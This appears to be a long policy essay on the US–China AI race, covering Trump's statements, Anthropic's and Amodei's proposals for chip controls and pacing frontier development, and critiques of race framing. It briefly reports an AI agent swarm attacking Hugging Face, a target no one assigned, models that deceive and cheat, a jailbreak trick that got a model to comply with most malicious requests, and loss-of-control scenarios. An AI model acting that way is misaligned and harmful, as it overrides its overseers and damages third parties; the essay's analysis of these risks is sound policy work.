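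Trump sounded more open to rules in a November interview with Ross Douthat. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) dates the interview to the Friday after the midterm elections, in which Trump's party had lost both chambers of Congress. Douthat asked whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety, and Trump said "absolutely", according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported that he told Douthat "I don't mind guardrails", but rejected any that would leave America in "a deep second position".

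This was a smaller change than it sounded, because he had already said "we can put guardrails" in September. Still, "a deep second position" is a usable limit if taken literally. A country that is a year ahead could lose several months to safety rules and still be in first place.

Douthat also pressed Trump on whether he thought the risk was worth taking because of China, or just not real. According to the fullest account of his answer, the Freedom Bunker blog post *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), Trump said the risk was "not nearly as real" as people claimed and "can be managed" by the Justice Department. As an example, he said officials had told the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail" after someone reported him for doing something bad with AI. Trump wouldn't name the man, so nobody can check the story.

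These are two different arguments for speed. If the danger is small, America has little reason to slow down, with or without China. If it's large, the argument depends on China being worse. Trump constantly appeals to China, but when Douthat made him choose, he relied on the danger being small, so evidence of serious accidents could weaken his position. Threats of jail might deter someone from knowingly misusing AI, but they do little to prevent an accident the developer didn't foresee.

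At a summit in Shenzhen later in November, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he also said of AI, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful", VOA reported.

### The safety argument for speed

Someone can take catastrophic risk much more seriously than Trump does and still want America to hurry. If several countries can build dangerous AI and none can stop the others, it is coming anyway, and it matters who builds it first. The leader could use a new model to find flaws in its power grid and banks, and fix them before a rival had a model that could exploit them. A democracy has courts, a press and elections to restrain how it uses the technology, and it could share its defenses with allies. If America held back, the same dangers would arrive a little later, and China would control the technology.

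I think this is the best version of the speed-first argument, since it treats safety as the goal instead of explaining the danger away.

But the argument only works if the leading country uses its lead to prepare defenses. Repairing the power grid takes time, and so does testing a model well enough to know what it can attack. A country that releases each model as soon as it's ready, to stay ahead, gives its defenders no more warning than it gives its enemies. So the argument supports gaining a lead and then giving up some of it to prepare defenses, which is closer to Schumer's position than to Trump's.

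The argument also covers misuse much better than loss of control. If developers can't control a system, it doesn't help much that they live in a democracy. Arbel and Tokson call it "extraordinarily reckless" to deploy an AI far more capable than humans before anyone can reliably align it. A defender of speed could reply that American developers would at least be more careful than Chinese ones, but that depends on how they behave under pressure, and racing adds to the pressure.

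The claim that China will build dangerous systems anyway also needs qualifying. If Chinese developers learn largely by copying American models, then the speed of American development partly determines when those systems arrive in China.

### Which rules the argument counts against

The five premises could all be true and a particular safety rule could still be a good idea. Suppose that a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *a* and raises the chance that China takes the lead by *b*. Let *C* be the harm a catastrophe would do and *D* the harm of a world led by Chinese AI. The rule is worth having when

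*a* × *C* > *b* × *D* + the rule's other costs.

The premises imply that *b* and *D* are greater than zero. To reject the rule, you also have to show that the right-hand side is larger, and whether it is depends on the rule. Arbel and Tokson similarly object that the benefits of leading don't justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology receives.

A long pause that only America observed would do badly on this test. If China kept up its pace, a six-month pause would erase the whole lead by Sacks's lower figure, so *b* would be large. The benefit *a* might also be smaller than hoped, because Chinese developers could still build the dangerous systems. Vance's warning was about a pause, and it is a strong argument against one.

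This argument is weak against incident reporting, because a company that must report accidents to the government can keep developing AI in the meantime. That makes *b* close to zero, so even a modest gain in safety would justify the rule.

Testing before release falls somewhere in between. The delay it causes depends largely on whether the developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one. If it can, a month of testing makes every release only one month late. If it has to stop and wait each time, the delay grows by another month with each model.

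Advocates of speed reply that small rules also add up. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who warned that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and the industry used this argument to campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws.

Some invented numbers illustrate why the reply is persuasive. If a rule slowed American progress by 2.5 percent while China's pace stayed the same, the lead would shrink by 0.3 months a year, and a six-month lead would last 20 years. The legislature that passed such a rule might think it harmless, but ten such rules would slow progress by 25 percent and use up the same lead in two years.

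Lawmakers should therefore consider the combined burden of their rules, and they have good reason to prefer one national rulebook to fifty. But the benefits of rules can also add up, and the first rule may still be worth having even if the tenth is too many. Trump has accepted the case for a national rulebook in principle. In December 2025 he signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier says Trump opposes the guardrails that exist and accepts only those that have yet to be written.

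## The case for doing both: keep the lead and regulate

People who want to keep the lead and regulate accept most of the premises of the case for speed, but they disagree with the speed-first camp about the purpose of a lead. They think a lead gives a country time, some of which it can use to test its models and strengthen its safeguards.

### Earning months and spending them

Export controls lengthen the lead by slowing China, and safety rules use some of it up by slowing America. If the lead is *L* months, the controls add *c* months and the rules cost *s* months, the United States stays ahead as long as

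*L* + *c* − *s* > 0.

If America began with a six-month lead, controls added four months and rules took away five, it would still be five months ahead. A cautious government would stop adding rules well before the lead reached zero, because nobody can measure the lead to the month.

Chip controls add to the lead only if a shortage of chips delays China's AI development. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with about one to two years. The conversion depends on how fast developers' compute is growing. If they multiply it by *g* each year, a country with *R* times its rival's compute is log *R* / log *g* years ahead. A tenfold advantage is therefore a lead of about two years if compute grows threefold a year, and one year if it grows tenfold.

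Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, partly because Chinese developers smuggle or rent American chips and copy American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely. Cutting China off today would therefore extend the American lead by at most about seven months, and probably by less, since Chinese researchers also learn from published work and gossip, which export rules can't stop.

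### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper of 14 May 2026, makes a detailed case for lengthening the lead and describes two futures. In the first, the American government has closed the gaps in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China doesn't get the equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules. In the second, the government has left the gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the lag by putting AI to work faster, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers across much of the developing world.

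Anthropic thinks a close race would undermine safety by pressuring companies to release models without careful testing and making governments hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". The company also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

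That evidence is a reason to worry about what Chinese developers would do with the best models. It is much weaker evidence on whether a close race would make American developers careless, and the case for a long lead depends on the claim that it would.

Anthropic asks the American government to stop China from getting restricted chips through smugglers and foreign data centers, to punish distillation, and to promote exports of American AI. Under its proposal, American developers would share information about attempts to copy their models. It wants little from China beyond talks on safety, which it expects to go better if America is far ahead.

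None of these requests is a safety rule for American developers. The paper is about how to earn time, and leaves open what anyone would have to do with it. (It also rejects the word "race", on the grounds that there is no finish line after which one side has won for good.)

### Amodei's demand for binding tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that the government should treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test each model for loss of control and for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also test its ability to automate AI research, which could bring the other dangers sooner. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

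The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a legislative framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, but companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, while the bill allows 72 hours.

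Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked for disclosure rules. Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a strict law might have made companies do a lot of useless work. He says this has happened with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, and that requirements that hardly matter can take 95 percent of the effort. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks of a lead as time to spend, because a badly designed rule takes as many months as a good one and makes nobody safer.

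In the same essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He backs two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as first steps towards tighter controls. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and he would like the whole world to join eventually. But those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, so to join, China's government would have to give up some of its present methods of rule.

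Amodei argued for tests and chip controls in separate parts of the essay. He did not estimate how many months of delay the tests would cause, or how many of those months the controls would offset.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) joined the two arguments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He had become convinced of this because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, a target no one had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

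His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They need the government's help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
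3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

For the second step, Amodei would prefer a law that covers every American frontier company, including those that won't cooperate, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

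Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors. He estimates that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

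The year or two Amodei wants is more time than the United States has. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and in September Amodei wrote that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". On those figures, the United States couldn't slow down for that long and stay ahead unless China also slowed down. It could with the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's first scenario, which may be why Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

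Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The New Indian Express objects to this, but the two goals are compatible because a wider lead gives the country more room to slow down. The plan's real conflict is between denying China chips and asking for its cooperation. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That first response was not encouraging, though Amodei might answer that Beijing will bargain more seriously when it is behind.

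American developers liked the plan better. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". He promised to admit evaluators too. Trump, however, rejected the slowdown.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

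### Anthropic's commercial interest

These policies would help Anthropic's business in some ways. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting how fast every company can move tends to preserve their current ranking. Chip controls also hurt Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices, and a ban on distillation would protect Anthropic's product from copying.

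The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel because new companies would struggle to pay for compliance. That charge is weaker against the June framework, which exempts companies below its revenue and spending thresholds. But a company that grew past them would still face the full cost. An agreement among the leading companies about how fast to develop AI could also greatly harm competition, even without compliance costs.

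Anthropic would also be among the first to suffer if a regulator could block releases, since it makes some of the most capable models. That interest is a good reason for someone else to set the pace and choose the evaluators. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's stated answer is no, because he wants Congress to make the rules binding.

### Chip controls and the administration's record

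Chip controls matter so much to this position because they provide most of the time that safety rules would use up. They can also limit distillation, since training a model on another model's outputs takes a fair amount of compute.

China has found ways around American export controls on chips. Anthropic cites a federal case in which prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Renting these chips was legal because American export law covered their sale but not their remote use.

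Trump and his officials say that America must win, and David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that "every month counts". If every month counts, the administration should have been strict about chip exports to China. Instead, in December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records on 19 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that, according to these records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

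The administration was also slow to act against evasion of its controls. As of September it had held back from harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and had not sanctioned Chinese companies caught distilling American models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on rented chips. A week later it restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping supply China, and with six other companies in the region.

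This record is more defensible than it first looks. Trump kept the controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Under a 2025 truce, Beijing guarantees the supply in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" for this reason, and that American data centers depend on Chinese components.

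But any credit for the lack of chip shipments belongs partly to Beijing. NDTV reports that China avoided the H200 to build up its own industry. The administration had been willing to sell.

A defender could also say that Trump defines winning differently. The AI Action Plan describes victory largely as building the biggest AI ecosystem and setting the world's standards. Selling chips to China can make sense by that measure, but much less so if the lead is the number of months by which American models are ahead. The administration can reasonably choose either measure, but it seems to have used market share to judge chip sales and months of lead to judge safety rules.

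Congress may restrict chip exports to China by law. In November, members of both parties circulated language on chips for the annual defense bill, including an updated AI OVERWATCH Act. That version would indefinitely bar companies from selling their best chips to China or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported adding chip restrictions. The act would lengthen the American lead if it worked, but it puts no safety duties on American developers, so Congress could easily pass it without the safety rules that the extra time is meant to allow.

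### Whether controls build up China's own AI

A critic of export controls can argue that they push China to do without American technology. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have more reason to buy Huawei's, and engineers who are short of chips have more reason to find ways to train models with fewer of them. The controls might then lengthen America's lead for a few years but shorten it later.

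The best recent evidence concerns open software and open-weight models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) uses data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to study four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024. The paper counts how often developers "forked" a project, or made their own copy of it, in the weeks around each event. It compares projects related to large language models with other projects, and China with the United States.

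Forks, or copies, of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese series, about one extra copy a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference was largest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues conclude that containment goes together with a more open and potentially more resilient Chinese AI industry, though they call this only an association.

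Even the association is shaky, because the paper infers where developers were from the time of day. It counts forks made at or before hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records time in Universal Time, and if the paper uses those times unconverted, its Chinese series includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York.

The study also found growing Chinese research into methods that save compute, such as shrinking models to run on weaker chips. However, it measured this as the number of Chinese papers minus the number of American ones. Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway, so the gap could have widened without Chinese researchers becoming more interested in saving compute.

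None of these measures shows how good Chinese chips or models became. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls. The H200 episode supports this. When Washington offered to sell those chips, Beijing still preferred to build up its own suppliers, so relaxing the controls doesn't seem to have slowed China's drive for independence. Anthropic also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argues that clever methods don't replace compute, because researchers need compute to discover them.

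The reply is less convincing on open models. If scarcity pushes Chinese companies to publish their models' trained parameters, the controls could lengthen America's lead and still make AI more dangerous, because anyone who downloads the models can strip out their safeguards. Anthropic itself warns of this danger. In May it saw signs that Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models private, but in November 80,000 Hours wrote that most still published theirs.

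### When opponents of regulation borrow the race

A company that warns about China while asking for regulation may weaken its own case. Anthropic tells politicians that AI could decide the balance of power, that China is close behind, and that a Chinese victory would be a disaster. Those are most of the premises of the argument for putting speed first, and a politician who believes them may well decide that safety rules are too risky.

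Something like this happened within days of Amodei's September essay. Trump responded that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Because the argument can be used to support any policy, it will help whoever has the most lobbyists.

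Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, found that people in Washington said they would feel more comfortable slowing down once America was further ahead, but nobody could say how far would be enough. Chinese models have been months behind for the past year by most measures, and people kept saying that China was catching up. Without a number, "get ahead first" can postpone regulation forever. Amodei wants a lead "as large as possible," which sets no threshold. Anthropic gives a figure of 12 to 24 months, but as a goal for export policy, not as the point at which rules should begin.

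Supporters of this position can reply that keeping quiet about China wouldn't help. Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation in 2018, before Anthropic existed, and somebody has to explain why a country with a rival can still have safety rules. But to answer Qian's objection, supporters need to specify how large a lead is enough to allow regulation. Congress could write that number into law. For example, it could require developers to test each new model for two months before release, as long as the best Chinese model was at least four months behind on an agreed set of measures. People would still argue about the measures, but the argument would be about when to regulate.

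The case for embedded evaluators doesn't depend on that argument, because they should slow development about as little as incident reporting does. Anthropic has begun working with them without waiting for China to fall further behind.

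## The case against the race framing

Anthropic rejects the word "race" even while it urges Washington to widen the American lead. Race critics reject a good deal more than the word. They make four complaints, and each one needs a different kind of evidence:

- The framing is inaccurate, because AI has no finish line and China isn't running towards the one Americans imagine.
- It is self-fulfilling, because two countries that believe they are racing will start to race.
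- It is self-interested, because it helps companies that want fewer rules and more public money.
- It is a bad guide to policy, because winning wouldn't bring what its advocates promise.

A reader can accept one of these objections and reject the rest. A race could be real and still not be worth winning, and a company could profit from the race framing even if it is true. The objections that the framing is inaccurate and that it is self-fulfilling are in tension, because if the framing has already caused a race, it is no longer inaccurate.

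In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that both the race narrative and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also granted that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", such as China's national targets. Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which attacked the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Transformer quotes his conclusion that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction".

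### Whether there is a finish line

The AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which ended when Americans landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no comparable endpoint, because developers can always build a more capable system. They also argue that when a leader speeds up, its rivals often do too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

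Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where much of the knowledge lies in factories and experienced staff. This exception matters because AI runs on the chips those machines make. A country might lose its lead in models but keep its lead in compute.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that the two countries are pursuing different goals. He distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race of secrecy and denial, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race that depends on whose technology people adopt. In his view, the United States invests in the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms.

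Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke make a similar argument in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that American companies are racing one another to build it and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as their excuse. Their argument depends on evidence about China's plans and spending, which could change. But if they're right, the race is a much easier problem for Congress, because all the companies in it are subject to American law. A binding rule could slow them all equally, as Schumer argued about competing companies in June 2023.

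The best candidate for a finish line is recursive self-improvement, because it could make a small lead permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning of people who expect the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the rest. They think the leader would use its growing advantage to design weapons and defenses that its rivals couldn't match.

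In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. His claim of a "fiction" is therefore more qualified than his title suggests, and the qualification matters more now that Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development. Arbel and Tokson, who expect diminishing returns, think competitors would catch up once their own systems started improving themselves, but that assumes the leader would let them.

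### Whether talk of a race starts one

Arbel and Tokson describe how a false belief in a race could become true. America invests more in AI because it fears China. China's leaders see the investment as a threat and respond with their own, and Americans then cite the Chinese investment as proof that they were right to worry. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look aggressive to the other.

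There is little direct evidence that the race framing is self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line, on the race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark from an unnamed person, but it describes the effect the theory predicts. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a series of essays from a Cambridge University project whose contributors think the framing is powerful more because it fulfills itself than because it is accurate. That is a judgment, though, and confirming it would take a decision that Beijing wouldn't otherwise have made.

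The timing also counts against this criticism. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, after Beijing had announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so American talk can't have caused that plan. It could have made the competition worse afterwards, but the chip controls are a more likely cause than any speech, since they gave Chinese companies a practical reason to replace American technology.

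Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling, but the analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, writes that it apparently already has. If Triolo is right, politicians can't end the race by no longer calling it one, because each government now has the other's real actions to respond to.

Triolo worries most about the moment when one side seems close to AGI. Its rival might attack its data centers, or Beijing might move against Taiwan, where American companies get their most advanced chips. Even some prominent advocates of competition worry about provoking a rival. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticized the proposal for resting on "threadbare evidence".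 A few months later Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed such a project in a paper with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they feared that a bid for exclusive control of superintelligence would provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack.

### The missile gap

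Critics of the race framing often compare it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans believed they were losing an arms race that the Soviet Union had barely entered.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces the public alarm to these two events. American ICBM tests failed that June and December, and in November the Gaither Report, a study for President Eisenhower, claimed there was a missile gap. Experts shared the fear. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at the RAND think tank, his colleagues were convinced that they were in "a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They thought the Soviets might blackmail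 the world with their missiles or launch a surprise attack.

In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate counted only four Soviet ICBMs, according to the timeline in Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*. By then the United States had rushed to build its own missiles and draw up plans for nuclear war.

It's hard to tell how much of this was a mistake and how much was a tactic. As a presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy said on television in October 1960 that the Soviets were going to be ahead in missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* accuses him of consistently mischaracterizing the trend, which suited Democrats that year. His defenders say he hadn't seen the intelligence. But Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that Allen Dulles, the CIA director, briefed Kennedy on Soviet missile capabilities that July. Still, the estimate of four missiles came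 seven months after the election, so Kennedy may have believed what he said.

The comparison fits some claims about AI well. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. He was warning of a hidden program while seeking money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

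The missile gap fits the present argument less well. In 1960 Americans were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. China's AI models exist, and anyone can download many of them and test them. The dispute now is mostly about what China's leaders want. Better surveillance could answer the earlier question, as the title of the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain: Resolving the Missile Gap with Technology* implies, but satellite photographs can't show what leaders intend. Kennedy also said that America was falling behind, while David Sacks says it is six to nine months ahead. If China turned out to be weaker than expected, the American lead would be longer than Sacks estimates.

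Unlike missiles, AI systems might be able to improve themselves. If they can, ignoring a real race could do much more harm than it would have in 1960, and so could running one carelessly. A hastily built missile doesn't start pursuing its own goals, but TIME has published a warning that advanced AI itself may win an AI race.

Defenders of the race framing could instead cite the wartime race for the atomic bomb, which the Lowy Institute argues "really did matter" because the war would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built one first. Even this example is mixed, because Germany had decided against a full bomb program in 1942. One false alarm doesn't prove that the next is false too, but it does support the Bulletin's advice to collect a lot of intelligence about rivals and assess it without listening to alarmists.

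### How companies brought the argument to Washington

Transformer's history of the race argument begins with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in 2017. In it, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank where Schumer later launched his SAFE framework, described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, found the argument used in three areas of policy. The first was antitrust. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same case in 2019. In 2021, after a trade association attacked the House antitrust bills on national security grounds, twelve former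 security officials signed a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to groups linked to or funded by big technology companies.

Business groups then used the argument against privacy law. In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive in a "global race with China". AI Now's third area is public money, where it says the race has "perhaps been the single most productive argument" for government support of AI. When Schmidt's national security commission closed in October 2021, he started a privately funded successor with the same aims, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The commission had warned that a few big companies dominated AI and that this threatened American competitiveness. But AI Now points out that a later plan to share computing power with researchers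 would probably involve renting it from those same companies.

The Biden administration didn't accept all of this. In its 2021 order on competition, it said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". China was also fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own antitrust law, which contradicted the claim that only America restrained its technology companies.

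The sums have grown since then. The Defense Department's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defense technology companies argued that the armed forces had to keep up with China. Transformer's account includes these examples:

| Date | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 2019 | Palantir and Scale AI | Wang told a House subcommittee that China spent three times as much on AI | Pentagon contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir; Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022 |
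| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | "The free world's very survival is at stake" | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing; he then started an investment fund, now over $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, SB 1047, which required safety tests |
| January 2025 | Wang | "America Must Win the AI War", in a full-page newspaper advertisement | A five-point plan for the new president |
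| March 2025 | OpenAI | More than 30 mentions of China in its comments on the Action Plan | Faster data center construction, government purchases and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, with money from Meta | State laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead" | Fewer state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | A political fund of over $100 million for candidates who favor the industry |

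Andreessen Horowitz opposed a bill and told voters that it would benefit China, whatever the firm's partners privately thought. This does not show whether the firm's opposition decided the bill's fate. Determining that would require examining the votes and vetoes.

### What the money proves

People's motives are harder to document than their spending. The "sales pitch" label is one official's opinion of Altman. Zuckerberg's notes show what he planned to say, not necessarily what he believed. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that companies selling services to anxious governments are probably motivated by profit, but it finds a "deep conviction" in the early writings of Amodei and Altman that AI is winner-take-all. Triolo quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei now wants America to stay as far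 ahead as possible. He may have changed his mind because of China's progress or because he runs an AI company, but outsiders can't tell which.

The argument over chips is better evidence that interests matter. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says America wins by denying them chips. Each company's theory of the race favors its own business. Both may be sincere, since it's easy to believe what benefits you, but they can't both be right about what the race requires.

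Some of the money also came from people with no product to sell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organizations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People from the center helped design Biden's chip controls. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this.

An argument isn't false just because the person making it profits from it. His company's contracts don't affect whether Wang's statement about Chinese spending is true, and Congress could have asked for the figures. A speaker's interest matters more when nobody can check the claim, as with Altman's claim about a secret Chinese project. Listeners should then discount what the speaker says.

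The same standard applies to the critics. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and he wants narrower export controls. The critics are also less independent of one another than a list of their works suggests. Transformer's history draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Graylin and Triolo have written together.

### What winning would bring

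In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what would happen next if America built AGI a year or two before China. If America then stood by while China caught up, it would have gained very little.

Arbel and Tokson think a lasting victory would require America to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. People who believe in a decisive advantage sometimes say much the same. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, the winner could shut down every other AI program by threat or force, although some advocates hope to be so far ahead that rivals would accept a deal. Politicians who promise to win the race rarely say which of these they mean. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm China, because many of its nuclear systems aren't connected to a network.

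This is a serious problem for anyone who promises permanent dominance, but much less so for someone who wants a year to repair power grids and test models, because that year is useful even if China catches up afterward.

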